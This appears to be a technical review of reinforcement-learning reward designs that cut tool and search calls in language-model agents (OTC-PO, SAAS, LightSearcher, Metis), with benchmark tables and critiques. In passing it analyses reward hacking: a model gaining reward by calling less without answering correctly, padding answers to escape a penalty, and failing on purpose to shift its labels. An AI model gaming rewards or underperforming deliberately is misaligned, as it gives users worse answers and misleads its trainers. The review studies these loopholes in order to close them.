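| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 (59.7) | 67.4 (61.2) | 41.9 (37.6) | 78.0 (68.3) |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 (39.6) | 58.7 (37.9) | 56.0 (35.9) | 67.2 (45.5) |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 (78.4) | 82.1 (76.0) | 60.6 (51.3) | 89.6 (77.6) |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 (27.1) | 26.5 (23.0) | 12.4 (11.2) | 34.1 (29.0) |
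| Bamboogle | 72.8 (71.0) | 70.4 (68.9) | 35.2 (33.3) | 74.6 (69.5) |
| PopQA | 52.7 (48.5) | 54.5 (51.1) | 41.4 (37.2) | 61.2 (55.7) |

On every test, Proof-of-Use had higher judged accuracy than all the other systems, including Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, which averaged about 54% and 55%. It beat DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools, by an average of 7.2 points on the judge's score and 4.6 on word overlap. The judge's score may overstate its accuracy somewhat, because Ma and colleagues also used a language model's judgments of correctness as a training reward. DeepResearcher had slightly higher word overlap on TriviaQA and Bamboogle, although Ma and colleagues claim clear improvements on both measures for every dataset outside the training data.

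These gains can't all be credited to the evidence rewards. Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher+ from scratch, but Proof-of-Use began by imitating examples from GPT-5. Imitation alone produced a weak model, so it doesn't fully explain the result, but it may have made the later reinforcement learning more effective. Separating the two effects would require a third model, trained on the same examples but then given only the ordinary reward for format and answers.

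The ablations compare versions of Proof-of-Use to show which parts help the model score well, but they do not measure how often the model ignored its evidence. Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed late in the run. With a fixed mixture of support and correctness instead of a shifting one, the model learned more slowly and reached a lower peak. Testing the model's sensitivity at two steps per rollout instead of one gave steadier training and a better final result.

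Ma and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of biomedical questions, with a search tool for medical papers that neither model had used in training. Proof-of-Use scored 45.6% on BioASQ and 48.7% on PQArefEval, compared with 38.9% and 42.1% for DeepResearcher. When the researchers added a tool that was irrelevant to the questions, DeepResearcher lost 7.1 and 4.5 points, while Proof-of-Use lost 1.7 and 0.4. Proof-of-Use was evidently better at avoiding an irrelevant tool, even though its reward had no term for choosing between tools.

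## A penalty measured against the fewest calls that worked: OTC-PO

Jin and colleagues rewarded Search-R1 only for correct answers, and their prompt told the model it could search "as many times as you want". Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, repeated this training with PPO. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that typically need only one search, their 7-billion-parameter (7B) model averaged 3.28 searches per question and their 3B model averaged 1.74. They concluded that larger models may rely too much on tools unless training penalizes overuse.

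OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), released in April 2025, lowers the reward for a correct answer if the model made more tool calls than the fewest that have worked for that question. With PPO, it cut the 7B model's searches to 1.04 per question with almost no loss of accuracy, but the 3B model's accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points. Other researchers later found that accuracy also fell on questions that need several searches. There is little evidence for the bolder claim that making fewer calls improves a model's own reasoning.

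### How OTC-PO sets the penalty

Wang and colleagues assume that each question has an optimal number of calls for a given model, namely the smallest number with which the model can reach the correct answer. Nobody knows this number in advance, so OTC-PO estimates it from the rollouts. Let m be the number of calls in a rollout, and n the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the same question. The GRPO version, OTC-GRPO, multiplies the outcome reward by a factor:

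factor = sin(πm ÷ (m + n)), if n is at least 1

factor = cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)), if n is 0

The angles are in radians, and c controls how quickly the factor falls. Wang and colleagues set c to the maximum number of calls, which is 4 for search and 3 for code. Their sine formula is longer but simplifies to this one. The table gives the factor for a correct answer in the search experiments.

| Fewest calls that worked (n) | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
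|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

When n is at least 1, the factor depends only on the ratio of m to n. Making four calls when two would do gives the same factor as making two when one would do. One extra call therefore lowers the factor less on a question that needs more calls, by 0.05 when n is 2 compared with 0.13 when n is 1.

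The empty cells should never occur, because when a correct rollout uses fewer calls than n, its number of calls becomes the new n. If the software updated n only after scoring the rollout, a correct answer from memory would get a factor of sin(0), which is 0.

A single group of rollouts gives a first estimate of n. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues lowered this estimate whenever a later pass over the same question gave a smaller value, because this made training more stable.

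The PPO version, OTC-PPO, has only one rollout per question in each training step, so it has no group to compare. Wang and colleagues considered tracking n over time but found that this made training much longer. OTC-PPO uses the cosine formula for every question, as if n were always 0. A correct answer to a question that requires a search therefore earns at most 0.87.

With this penalty, the first search raises the expected reward only if it multiplies accuracy by more than about 1.15, and the second only if it multiplies accuracy by another 1.22. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time from memory and 45% of the time after a search has an expected reward of 0.40 without the search and 0.39 with it.

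When every rollout in a group answers correctly, OTC-GRPO gives some of them a negative advantage, as other call penalties under GRPO do. *AdaTIR* calls this "sign reversal".

### Why the factor multiplies the reward

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the factor to the outcome reward. They found that training was unstable and that the model could increase its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, but they give no figures for this experiment. Under OTC-PPO's formula, a wrong answer with no searches would have earned 1, while a correct answer after four searches would have earned 1.5.

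Wang and colleagues also discuss a variant in which the outcome reward includes points for correct formatting. Even with multiplication, a wrong answer can then earn some reward, and it earns more with fewer calls. They consider this reasonable because fewer calls use fewer resources. But if every answer in a group is wrong and well formatted, GRPO would scale these small differences in reward up to full-size advantages. Training could then discourage searching on the questions the model can't yet answer. Search-R1's original reward has no points for formatting, so it avoids this problem.

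Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that multiplication preserves accuracy, adapting an argument from work on shortening text-only reasoning. The argument concerns an ideal model that can answer every question correctly, which never has to give up accuracy to make fewer calls. But if a model is 40% accurate from memory and 45% accurate with a search, OTC-PPO rewards it for skipping the search and losing the five points.

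Another experiment multiplied the whole reward by a constant, α. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered the 7B model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.6% to 35.4% and increased its searches from 1.04 to 1.57 per question. With α at 3, accuracy was 38.9%. These results don't show what a stronger penalty would do, because α scales the reward for correctness along with the penalty. Under GRPO, α would cancel out. Changing c would have been a better test, since c sets how steeply the factor falls.

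### Accuracy and searches

Wang and colleagues trained the search models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives exact match in percent, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

| Model and training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Search-R1 with PPO | 40.3 (1.74) | 27.9 (1.72) |
| 3B, OTC-PPO | 35.5 (1.01) | 26.0 (1.03) |
| 3B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 40.4 (1.43) | 31.2 (1.80) |
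| 3B, OTC-GRPO | 44.4 (1.01) | 36.5 (1.39) |
| 7B, Search-R1 with PPO | 44.9 (3.28) | 38.0 (3.74) |
| 7B, OTC-PPO | 44.6 (1.04) | 38.3 (1.46) |
| 7B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 39.9 (1.70) | 34.1 (2.11) |
| 7B, OTC-GRPO | 44.4 (0.99) | 36.6 (1.01) |

OTC-PPO removed about two-thirds of the 7B model's searches with almost no change in accuracy. The 3B model made fewer searches to begin with, and it became less accurate on both sets. OTC-GRPO did better than Search-R1 with GRPO in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.3 points, while searching less. Those gains may not come from searching less, because GRPO training tended to collapse early, and Wang and colleagues report that OTC-PO delayed the collapse substantially.

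The 7B PPO models have similar total scores but answer somewhat different questions correctly. On Natural Questions, OTC-PPO was right and the Search-R1 model wrong on 6.5% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 6.9%. In the same analysis, OTC-GRPO gained 7.3% and lost 10.7% against the PPO baseline. That net loss of 3.4 points doesn't fit well with the overall scores, which differ by only 0.5.

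The next table covers five test sets from which the models saw no training questions.

| Model and training | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Search-R1 with PPO | 56.6 (1.58) | 42.5 (1.63) | 25.8 (1.68) | 5.1 (1.92) | 6.3 (1.77) |
| 3B, OTC-PPO | 55.1 (1.01) | 40.9 (1.01) | 23.5 (1.05) | 4.5 (1.05) | 6.3 (1.02) |
| 3B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 58.7 (1.46) | 34.5 (1.54) | 25.7 (1.99) | 8.4 (2.26) | 20.3 (1.86) |
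| 3B, OTC-GRPO | 60.8 (1.05) | 44.1 (1.03) | 34.1 (1.56) | 12.4 (1.73) | 26.6 (1.55) |
| 7B, Search-R1 with PPO | 59.6 (3.35) | 42.0 (3.32) | 32.6 (4.12) | 13.5 (4.29) | 37.5 (3.64) |
| 7B, OTC-PPO | 62.3 (1.07) | 42.5 (1.08) | 36.3 (1.87) | 15.2 (1.94) | 39.1 (1.83) |
| 7B, Search-R1 with GRPO | 57.8 (1.70) | 41.1 (1.75) | 34.0 (2.52) | 13.0 (2.62) | 20.3 (1.86) |
| 7B, OTC-GRPO | 59.7 (0.43) | 43.1 (0.74) | 31.1 (0.94) | 13.0 (1.22) | 25.0 (0.78) |

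(Wang and colleagues print identical Bamboogle figures for the 3B and 7B Search-R1 models with GRPO, which may be a copying error.)

The 3B model trained with OTC-PPO searched about once on every test set, including MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. It seems to have learned to search once regardless of what each question needs. The 7B version did adjust, searching about once on TriviaQA and PopQA and nearly twice on the other three. It was also more accurate than the Search-R1 model with PPO on all five sets. The 7B OTC-GRPO model searched least of all and lost 2.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

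A second search may still be worth making on such questions. Wang and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model with OTC-GRPO. It made 1.96 searches per HotpotQA question instead of 1.01 and scored 38.6% instead of 36.6%. On Natural Questions, it also searched more but scored 1.5 points lower.

### An unusual baseline and a different prompt

Wang and colleagues measured their largest savings against a reproduction of the 7B Search-R1 model trained with PPO, which may not be a typical baseline. Jin and colleagues' original model scored 48.0% on Natural Questions, 3.1 points above the reproduction, and 43.3% on HotpotQA, 5.3 points above it. The other three reproductions came within 2 points of the originals on both datasets. OTC-PPO scores higher than the reproduced 7B model on most of the seven datasets, but lower than the original on all of them.

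The reproduced model also searched unusually often, averaging more than four searches per question on two test sets, although Wang and colleagues give four as the limit. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, trained a 7B Search-R1 model that made only 1.05 searches per question across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. A 3B Search-R1 model trained for *AdaTIR* made almost exactly one search per question on all seven test sets. That run ended after 200 training steps because longer runs tend to collapse. Search-R1 searches more as training continues, so the average depends partly on when training stops.

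This weakens the conclusion that larger models overuse tools. That conclusion rests on only two model sizes, and with GRPO the difference between them on Natural Questions was small, at 1.43 searches for the 3B model and 1.70 for the 7B model.

Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt in the search experiments. They removed the permission to search without limit and added the instruction "You need to make every search call count and gain helpful results," which they describe as telling the model to call tools only when necessary. They don't report a model trained with the new prompt and the old reward, so some of the reduction in searches could come from the prompt.

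The code experiments don't have this problem, because the prompt stayed the same. Wang and colleagues applied OTC-GRPO to ToRL, Li and colleagues' recipe for training models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and allowed at most three calls per problem. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved, with the average number of calls in brackets.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
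|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ToRL | 23.3 (2.2) | 23.3 (2.3) |
| 1.5B, OTC-GRPO | 20.0 (1.1) | 20.0 (1.1) |
| 7B, reinforcement learning without tools | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 7B, ToRL | 36.7 (2.1) | 26.7 (2.1) |
| 7B, OTC-GRPO | 36.7 (0.7) | 23.3 (0.8) |

The reward can evidently cut calls by half or more without help from the prompt. Each set contains 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem. OTC-GRPO solved one fewer than ToRL in three of the four comparisons and the same number in the fourth. These losses could easily be due to chance. But the table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' statement that their method somewhat improves accuracy when the model gets larger, at least not compared with ToRL.

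On AIME 2024, the 7B model trained without tools solved only one problem fewer than ToRL, so it isn't surprising that the penalty could remove most of the tool calls. AIME 2025 is a harder test, because ToRL solved six more problems there than the model without tools.

### A later test finds a loss on harder questions

Chen and colleagues tested OTC-PO as a baseline for their own method. This table gives exact match, averaged over the test sets of each kind, with searches per question in brackets. The questions that need several searches come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

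| Model and training | Questions that need several searches | Questions that typically need one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 45.4 (3.16) | 55.0 (1.41) |
| Qwen3-4B, OTC-PO | 41.3 (2.06) | 54.9 (1.02) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 | 43.2 (3.77) | 54.0 (1.05) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OTC-PO | 40.7 (1.56) | 53.9 (1.00) |

OTC-PO barely changed accuracy on the simpler questions. On the others, it cut searches by a third to more than half, and accuracy fell by 4.1 and 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind train a model to make fewer calls whether or not it needs them.

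Wang and colleagues had found no such loss for a 7B model on HotpotQA. The strength of the baseline may explain the difference, since a model that gains less accuracy from its searches also loses less when it makes fewer of them. Chen and colleagues' 7B Search-R1 model scored 46.6% on HotpotQA, and OTC-PO lowered this to 42.2%. Both scores are higher than any that Wang and colleagues report for HotpotQA.

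This replication is imperfect. *AdaTIR* notes that the official code for OTC-PO is not public, so Chen and colleagues probably had to write their own version, and they had a competing method to promote. *AdaTIR* also includes OTC-PO in a comparison table, but it reuses the figures Wang and colleagues published, so they aren't independent evidence.

Chen and colleagues' own method, AKBE, suggests that some searches can be removed without lowering accuracy. During training, the model attempts each question both with and without the search engine. If an attempt without it succeeds, the model learns to imitate that one. If only attempts with it succeed, the model imitates the one with the fewest searches. Like OTC-PO, AKBE uses the fewest calls that worked, but it gives the model that attempt to copy instead of penalizing other correct rollouts against it. With AKBE, Qwen3-4B scored 46.8% on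 the harder questions with 2.60 searches on average, compared with 45.4% and 3.16 for Search-R1.

### Correct answers per call

Wang and colleagues summarize their results with a measure they call *tool productivity*:

tool productivity = number of correct answers ÷ total number of tool calls

On Natural Questions, OTC-PPO raised the 7B model's productivity from 0.136 to 0.429, an increase of 215%. This is the largest improvement they report.

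Productivity can rise while accuracy falls. For the 3B model, productivity rose by 51% on the same questions, but exact match fell by 4.8 points. In Chen and colleagues' test of Qwen3-4B on the harder questions, OTC-PO had higher productivity than AKBE, but its accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower. Productivity also has no upper limit as calls approach zero. If a model made one search per hundred questions and answered 27% correctly, its productivity would be 27, about 60 times that of the best model in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

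Comparing the searches saved with the correct answers lost is more informative. Per 100 Natural Questions items, the 7B model trained with OTC-PPO made 224 fewer searches and gave 0.3 fewer correct answers. The 3B model made 73 fewer searches and gave 4.8 fewer correct answers, a loss of one for every 15 searches saved. The tradeoff is attractive for the 7B model at almost any price per search, but for the 3B model it makes sense only if searches are expensive or wrong answers do little harm.

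### When the fewest calls are too few

The estimate n shows that a certain number of calls has worked once, but not how reliably that number works. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time after one search and 90% of the time after two. One search has sometimes been enough, so n is 1. The expected reward is 0.80 for one search and 0.90 × 0.87, or about 0.78, for two. OTC-PO therefore favours one search, even though two searches are ten percentage points more accurate.

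A lucky guess can set n lower still. If a model guesses correctly in 2% of its attempts from memory, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 such attempts. Once it succeeds, n stays at 0, so a correct answer after two searches earns 0.71 instead of the 1 it would earn if n were 2.

GRPO limits the damage from this low estimate. If a group has two correct rollouts that each searched twice and two wrong ones that didn't search, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the correct ones receive a reward of 0.71 or 1. The estimate matters when correct rollouts in a group made different numbers of calls, because it changes how much more training reinforces the ones with fewer calls.

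*AdaTIR* makes the opposite criticism, that the group minimum is a biased estimate and can leave redundant calls in place. This happens when even the correct rollout with the fewest calls includes an unnecessary one. If that rollout searches twice and one search would have been enough, n is 2 and OTC-PO does not penalize the extra search.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, object that n is used to judge the model but also changes with it. As the model finds solutions with fewer calls, n falls and the standard becomes stricter. They instead fix a budget for each task before training.

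### Do fewer calls improve the model's own reasoning?

Wang and colleagues borrow the term *cognitive offloading* from psychology to describe a model's habit of using a tool for work it could do itself. They claim that language models overuse tools and underdevelop their own reasoning when nothing penalizes tool use. They also claim that minimizing calls maximizes the model's internal reasoning ability.

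Chen and colleagues offer some support for the first claim. They took questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly with zero, one or two searches after 20 steps of training, and tested the model on them again after 240 steps. It now searched much more on all three groups, and misleading search results had turned some correct answers into wrong ones. This shows that the model came to rely more on search, even for questions it had answered from memory, but not that it could no longer answer them that way.

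Not all models overuse tools, however. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), calls by a model with image tools fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training, which the paper attributes to an implicit penalty on unnecessary calls. The DeepEyes model trained without a bonus also stopped zooming.

For the second claim, Wang and colleagues rely mainly on case studies. In the main example, four models answer the same question correctly. Search-R1 makes several searches that add little, OTC-PPO writes a single, more informative query, and OTC-GRPO answers without searching. The example shows different search behavior, but OTC-GRPO may have been able to answer this question without searching all along.

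The TriviaQA result raises the same doubt on a larger scale. The 7B OTC-GRPO model averaged 0.43 searches per question, so it answered at least 57% of the questions without searching, and it was slightly more accurate than the Search-R1 model trained with GRPO. Jin and colleagues trained a 7B model to reason without a search engine, and it scored 53.9% on TriviaQA. The OTC-GRPO model may have learned from the penalty to use knowledge it already had, which is useful but different from reasoning better.

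A more direct test would compare the two trained models with the tool disabled. *AdaTIR* includes such a test for its own penalty, which applies only to correct answers on questions that the model doesn't find too hard. With code execution disabled, its model scored 4.8 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained without the penalty. On GSM8K, which has simpler problems, the 7B version with code available solved 92.8% of problems with 0.02 calls per problem, while the one trained without the penalty solved 91.0% with 0.83.

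This is better evidence than a case study, though it concerns a different penalty. The way the test disables the tool may also favour the model that rarely uses it. When a model tries to run code, the software returns a message that the code was not executed and an instruction to continue. A model that usually runs code may use much of its 4,096-token limit on programs that never run. Telling both models at the start to solve the problem in text would remove that disadvantage.

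The later NeurIPS version of Wang and colleagues' paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, makes more cautious claims. Its abstract says only that excessive tool calling "may also shift reliance toward external tools" and that accuracy remains comparable "especially for the larger models".

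## Penalties that depend on whether a question needs the tool: SAAS and Metis

OTC-PO compares every correct rollout with the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer, but a single success does not show whether the model can reliably do without the tool. SAAS, which researchers at Xiamen and Jilin Universities released in May 2026, tests this separately by having the model attempt each training question both with and without a search engine. The penalty for searching then depends on how the model did without it. SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67%, while average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

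Metis, an Alibaba model for images and text released in April 2026, is trained with separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency rather than by sorting questions this way. Keeping them separate means the weight on efficiency still matters under GRPO. Its developers report that tool calls fell from 98% to 2%, but don't say clearly what they counted.

### Why one penalty does not suit every question

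A penalty of 0.05 per search would still leave searching with the higher expected reward on a question where searching raises accuracy from 10% to 60%.

Under GRPO, a penalty on searches can discourage the model from searching when it needs to. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers and every rollout for a question fails, training favours the rollouts that searched least, even though the model can't yet answer the question. Applying the penalty only to correct answers prevents this, but the model may still learn to search less on easy questions and then do the same on hard ones.

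In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed penalty before designing their own. Searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of a model rewarded only for its answers, and training collapsed around step 250. They don't give the size of the penalty or say whether it applied to wrong answers, so we can't tell which of these was responsible for the poor results.

They also found that the set of questions needing a search changes during training. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a list of which questions need a search would soon be out of date if it were made before training.

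### How SAAS sets the penalty

For each question, the model produces four rollouts with search disabled and four with search enabled, each of the latter limited to five searches. The results determine how SAAS treats the question. In the table, N is the number of searches in a rollout, and N_min is the smallest N among the correct search-enabled rollouts.

| Result | How SAAS treats the question | Search term |
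|---|---|---|
| At least two of the four rollouts without search are correct | No search needed | −0.05 × N |
| None without search is correct, but at least one with search is | Search needed | −0.05 × max(0, N − N_min) |
| Anything else | Undetermined | 0 |

The accuracy reward is F1, the word-overlap score that Song and colleagues used for R1-Searcher. The search term applies only to a perfect score:

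reward = F1 + search term, if F1 = 1

reward = F1, otherwise

A fully correct answer after three searches therefore gets a reward of 0.85 if the question needs no search, 0.95 if the question needs search and another rollout succeeded with two searches, and 1 if the question is undetermined.

Two correct answers out of four is a fairly low threshold. If a model answers a question correctly from memory half the time, SAAS will classify the question as needing no search in about 69% of cases, even if searching would raise accuracy to 90%.

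Tang and colleagues normalise the two groups' rewards separately because they are on different scales. Suppose all four rollouts without search are wrong, and all four with search are right after the same number of searches. In a single group of eight, the rollouts without search would get an advantage of −1. Training would discourage their reasoning, although they failed only because they had no search engine. With separate groups, every advantage is 0. But the model then doesn't learn from this evidence that searching helped. It can learn the value of searching only from differences among the four rollouts that could search.

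Separate groups also make the labels hard to exploit. A model could avoid the full penalty by failing on purpose whenever search is disabled, since SAAS would then treat the question as needing search. But a rollout that fails on purpose gets no reward for lowering the search penalty in the other group, and it gets a lower advantage than any successful rollout in its own group.

GRPO still magnifies the penalty when all the search-enabled rollouts are correct. This is often harmless when the question needs no search, because the model has just answered it at least twice without searching, but it is riskier when the question does need search.

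In the earlier example, the model is right 80% of the time after one search and 90% after two. If the search-enabled group has two rollouts of each kind, the expected reward is about 0.86 with two searches and 0.80 with one. But averaged over all possible outcomes, the advantage of the two-search rollouts is about 0.85 lower than that of the one-search rollouts. Without the penalty, it would be about 0.22 higher. SAAS can therefore discourage a useful second search, much as OTC-PO can.

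### Can a nearly correct answer earn more than a correct one?

The search term applies only when F1 is exactly 1, so a slightly imperfect answer avoids the penalty. In the perfume question from *Search-R1*, the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". The answer "McComb, Mississippi, USA" has one extra word, so its F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. If SAAS classifies the question as needing no search and the model searches five times, the exact answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the longer one gets 0.80.

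The table shows how many penalized searches it takes before adding a word increases the reward.

| Words in the reference answer | F1 with one extra word | Penalized searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 7 (above the limit) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 |

An exact answer with few searches still earns the most. "McComb, Mississippi" after three searches earns 0.85, more than the longer answer can earn after any number of searches. The loophole therefore matters mainly when every rollout in the group searches heavily. If all four rollouts make five searches and only one adds "USA", that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three exact answers get −0.58 each.

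This probably happened rarely. Tang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model averaged about two searches when the penalty began, and most answers to this kind of question are short. The model's average F1 dipped only slightly and then stayed stable, which would not have happened if it had started padding most of its answers. Padding wouldn't show up in the final accuracy figures, however, because GPT-4 judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference and would probably accept the extra word.

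Multiplying instead of gating would close the loophole. With a reward of F1 × (1 − 0.05 × N), the exact answer after five searches would still earn 0.75, but the longer answer would earn 0.60.

### What SAAS saved and what it cost

Tang and colleagues trained three models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Their main comparison was between SAAS and search models such as HiPRAG, which also rewards individual reasoning steps. The 3B SAAS model was more accurate than HiPRAG (45.8% against 43.6%), and the 7B model was slightly less accurate (48.7% against 49.8%). Both made far fewer searches than HiPRAG.

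Comparing SAAS with the same models trained by GRPO on F1 alone isolates its effect better. This table gives judged accuracy in percent, averaged over the test sets for each kind of question, with searches per question in brackets. The simpler questions come from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, and the others from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

| Model and training | Questions that typically need one search | Questions that need several |
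|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, F1 only | 54.0 (1.88) | 40.8 (2.54) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS | 52.6 (0.80) | 40.6 (1.36) |
| Qwen3-4B, F1 only | 57.8 (1.68) | 50.4 (2.61) |
| Qwen3-4B, SAAS | 57.4 (0.93) | 49.3 (1.49) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, F1 only | 56.7 (2.33) | 45.2 (3.40) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAAS | 56.4 (0.77) | 42.9 (1.12) |

SAAS greatly reduced the number of searches on simpler questions while barely lowering the two bigger models' scores. The 7B model lost more on the four test sets whose questions need several searches, including 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It made barely more than one search per question on these sets, so SAAS probably removed some useful searches. Chen and colleagues measured roughly the same loss, 2.5 points, for OTC-PO with a 7B model on the same four sets. With Qwen3-4B, the loss was 1.1 points for SAAS and 4.1 for OTC-PO. The two teams used different scoring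 and baselines, and Tang and colleagues did not test OTC-PO, so we can't say with confidence that SAAS is better.

SAAS reduced unnecessary searches but didn't eliminate them. On questions they could answer from memory, models trained on F1 alone searched every time, while models trained with SAAS searched 46% to 61% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also report that the share of redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3% for the 7B model. But they counted a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agreed with the retrieved documents, which is closer to the definition of an unnecessary call. In their first experiment with outcome rewards, they instead counted searches made after the model had enough evidence, and the share reached about half.

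### Which parts of SAAS mattered

SAAS first trains on F1 alone and introduces the penalty when validation accuracy stops improving. With the 3B model, the full method reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy to 40.9%, with 0.95 searches. Keeping the labels from the original model, instead of updating them during training, gave 42.8% with 1.07 searches.

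The researchers also varied how many rollouts without search had to be correct before SAAS treated a question as needing no search. Accuracy was 43.1% with a threshold of one, 45.8% with two, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four.

The results for thresholds of three and four are odd, because a stricter threshold applies the full penalty to fewer questions, which should move accuracy towards the 46.5% of the model trained without any penalty. Tang and colleagues suggest that strict thresholds make the labels less stable, but they report no repeated runs, and ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop. If scores vary by two or three points from run to run, the benefit of updating the labels is uncertain too, but the benefit of delaying the penalty is more likely to be real.

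SAAS also did not test the two groups of rollouts without the penalty. Half of its rollouts practise answering from memory, and that practice alone might reduce searching somewhat.

### LightSearcher: a minimum that never rises

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, released an earlier search penalty in December 2025. Their method records n, the fewest calls in any past rollout that answered a question with an F1 of at least 0.8. For a rollout with m calls, the tool term is

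tool term = e^(−0.75 × max(0, m − n)), if F1 is at least 0.8

tool term = 0, otherwise

and the reward is 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × tool term, or −1 if the format is wrong.

An exact answer earns a reward of 1 with no excess calls, 0.74 with one, 0.61 with two and 0.55 with three. The first excess call lowers the reward by 0.26, about five times as much as in SAAS, and each further call lowers it by less than half as much as the one before. If one search has been enough in the past, a second raises the expected reward only if it multiplies accuracy by more than about 1.36. A second search that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% would therefore not increase the expected reward.

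The gate is safer than the one in SAAS. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 or higher always earns more than 0.40, however many calls it took, and any other answer earns less. "McComb, Mississippi, USA" just reaches the 0.8 threshold, so adding "USA" doesn't avoid the penalty.

With the record of past successes, one lucky guess from memory lowers n to 0 for the rest of training, as in OTC-PO. The model attempts each question 120 times (10 passes with 12 rollouts each), so even if each attempt has only a 2% chance of a lucky guess, the chance of at least one is 91%. In SAAS, a lucky guess affects only the current group, and the chance of at least one in four attempts is about 8%.

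Lan and colleagues say they penalize excess calls only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. However, their formula penalizes any correct answer that took more calls than the recorded minimum, without checking whether the model needed the tool.

LightSearcher also adds guidelines and an example of a successful rollout to the training prompts. A language model writes the guidelines every five steps by comparing high-reward and low-reward rollouts. An ablation with a 7B model on HotpotQA tested the penalty with and without these additions.

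| Training | Judged accuracy (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 63.1 | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 58.1 | 1.03 |
| Advice and example only | 65.3 | 2.06 |
| Full LightSearcher | 64.2 | 1.62 |

On its own, the penalty halved the number of calls but lowered accuracy by five points. With the advice and the example in the prompt, it reduced calls by about a fifth and accuracy by 1.1 points. The advice may have helped the model decide which searches to keep. By step 300, though, the advice also included an instruction to use as few calls as possible, so some of the reduction may have come from the prompt.

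The researchers report that LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer calls across four test sets than ReSearch, a model that another team trained to search by reinforcement learning. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, LightSearcher made fewer calls on the questions it got wrong (1.26) than on those it got right (1.34). On the other three, it made more calls on the questions it got wrong. The model may have stopped searching too early on difficult questions.

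### Metis: separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency

SAAS, LightSearcher and OTC-PO all combine accuracy and efficiency into one reward before GRPO computes the advantage. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that this is a mistake. Their method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), computes a separate advantage for each and then combines the two. They used it to train Metis from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Metis can run Python code and search the web with text or an image.

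The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct format, and GRPO normalises it over all 16 rollouts as usual. The efficiency reward for a correct rollout with T tool calls is

efficiency reward = 1 ÷ (T + 1)

so a correct answer without tools earns 1, one call earns 0.5 and three calls earn 0.25. HDPO normalises this reward only among the correct rollouts. Wrong rollouts get an efficiency advantage of 0, as does a rollout that is the only correct one. Training then uses a loss for each advantage, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency. Apart from the limits that the algorithm places on each update, this is like training on

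combined advantage = accuracy advantage + 0.15 × efficiency advantage

The next table compares this with the design Yan and colleagues criticise, which adds an efficiency reward to the accuracy reward first. In the summed versions, the efficiency reward also applies to wrong answers. The group has four well-formatted rollouts, and a correct answer is worth 1.

| Rollout | Summed, weight 0.1 | Summed, weight 1 | HDPO |
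|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | +1.07 | +1.40 | +1.15 |
| Correct, three calls | +0.92 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| Wrong, no calls | −0.92 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, three calls | −1.07 | −1.40 | −1.00 |

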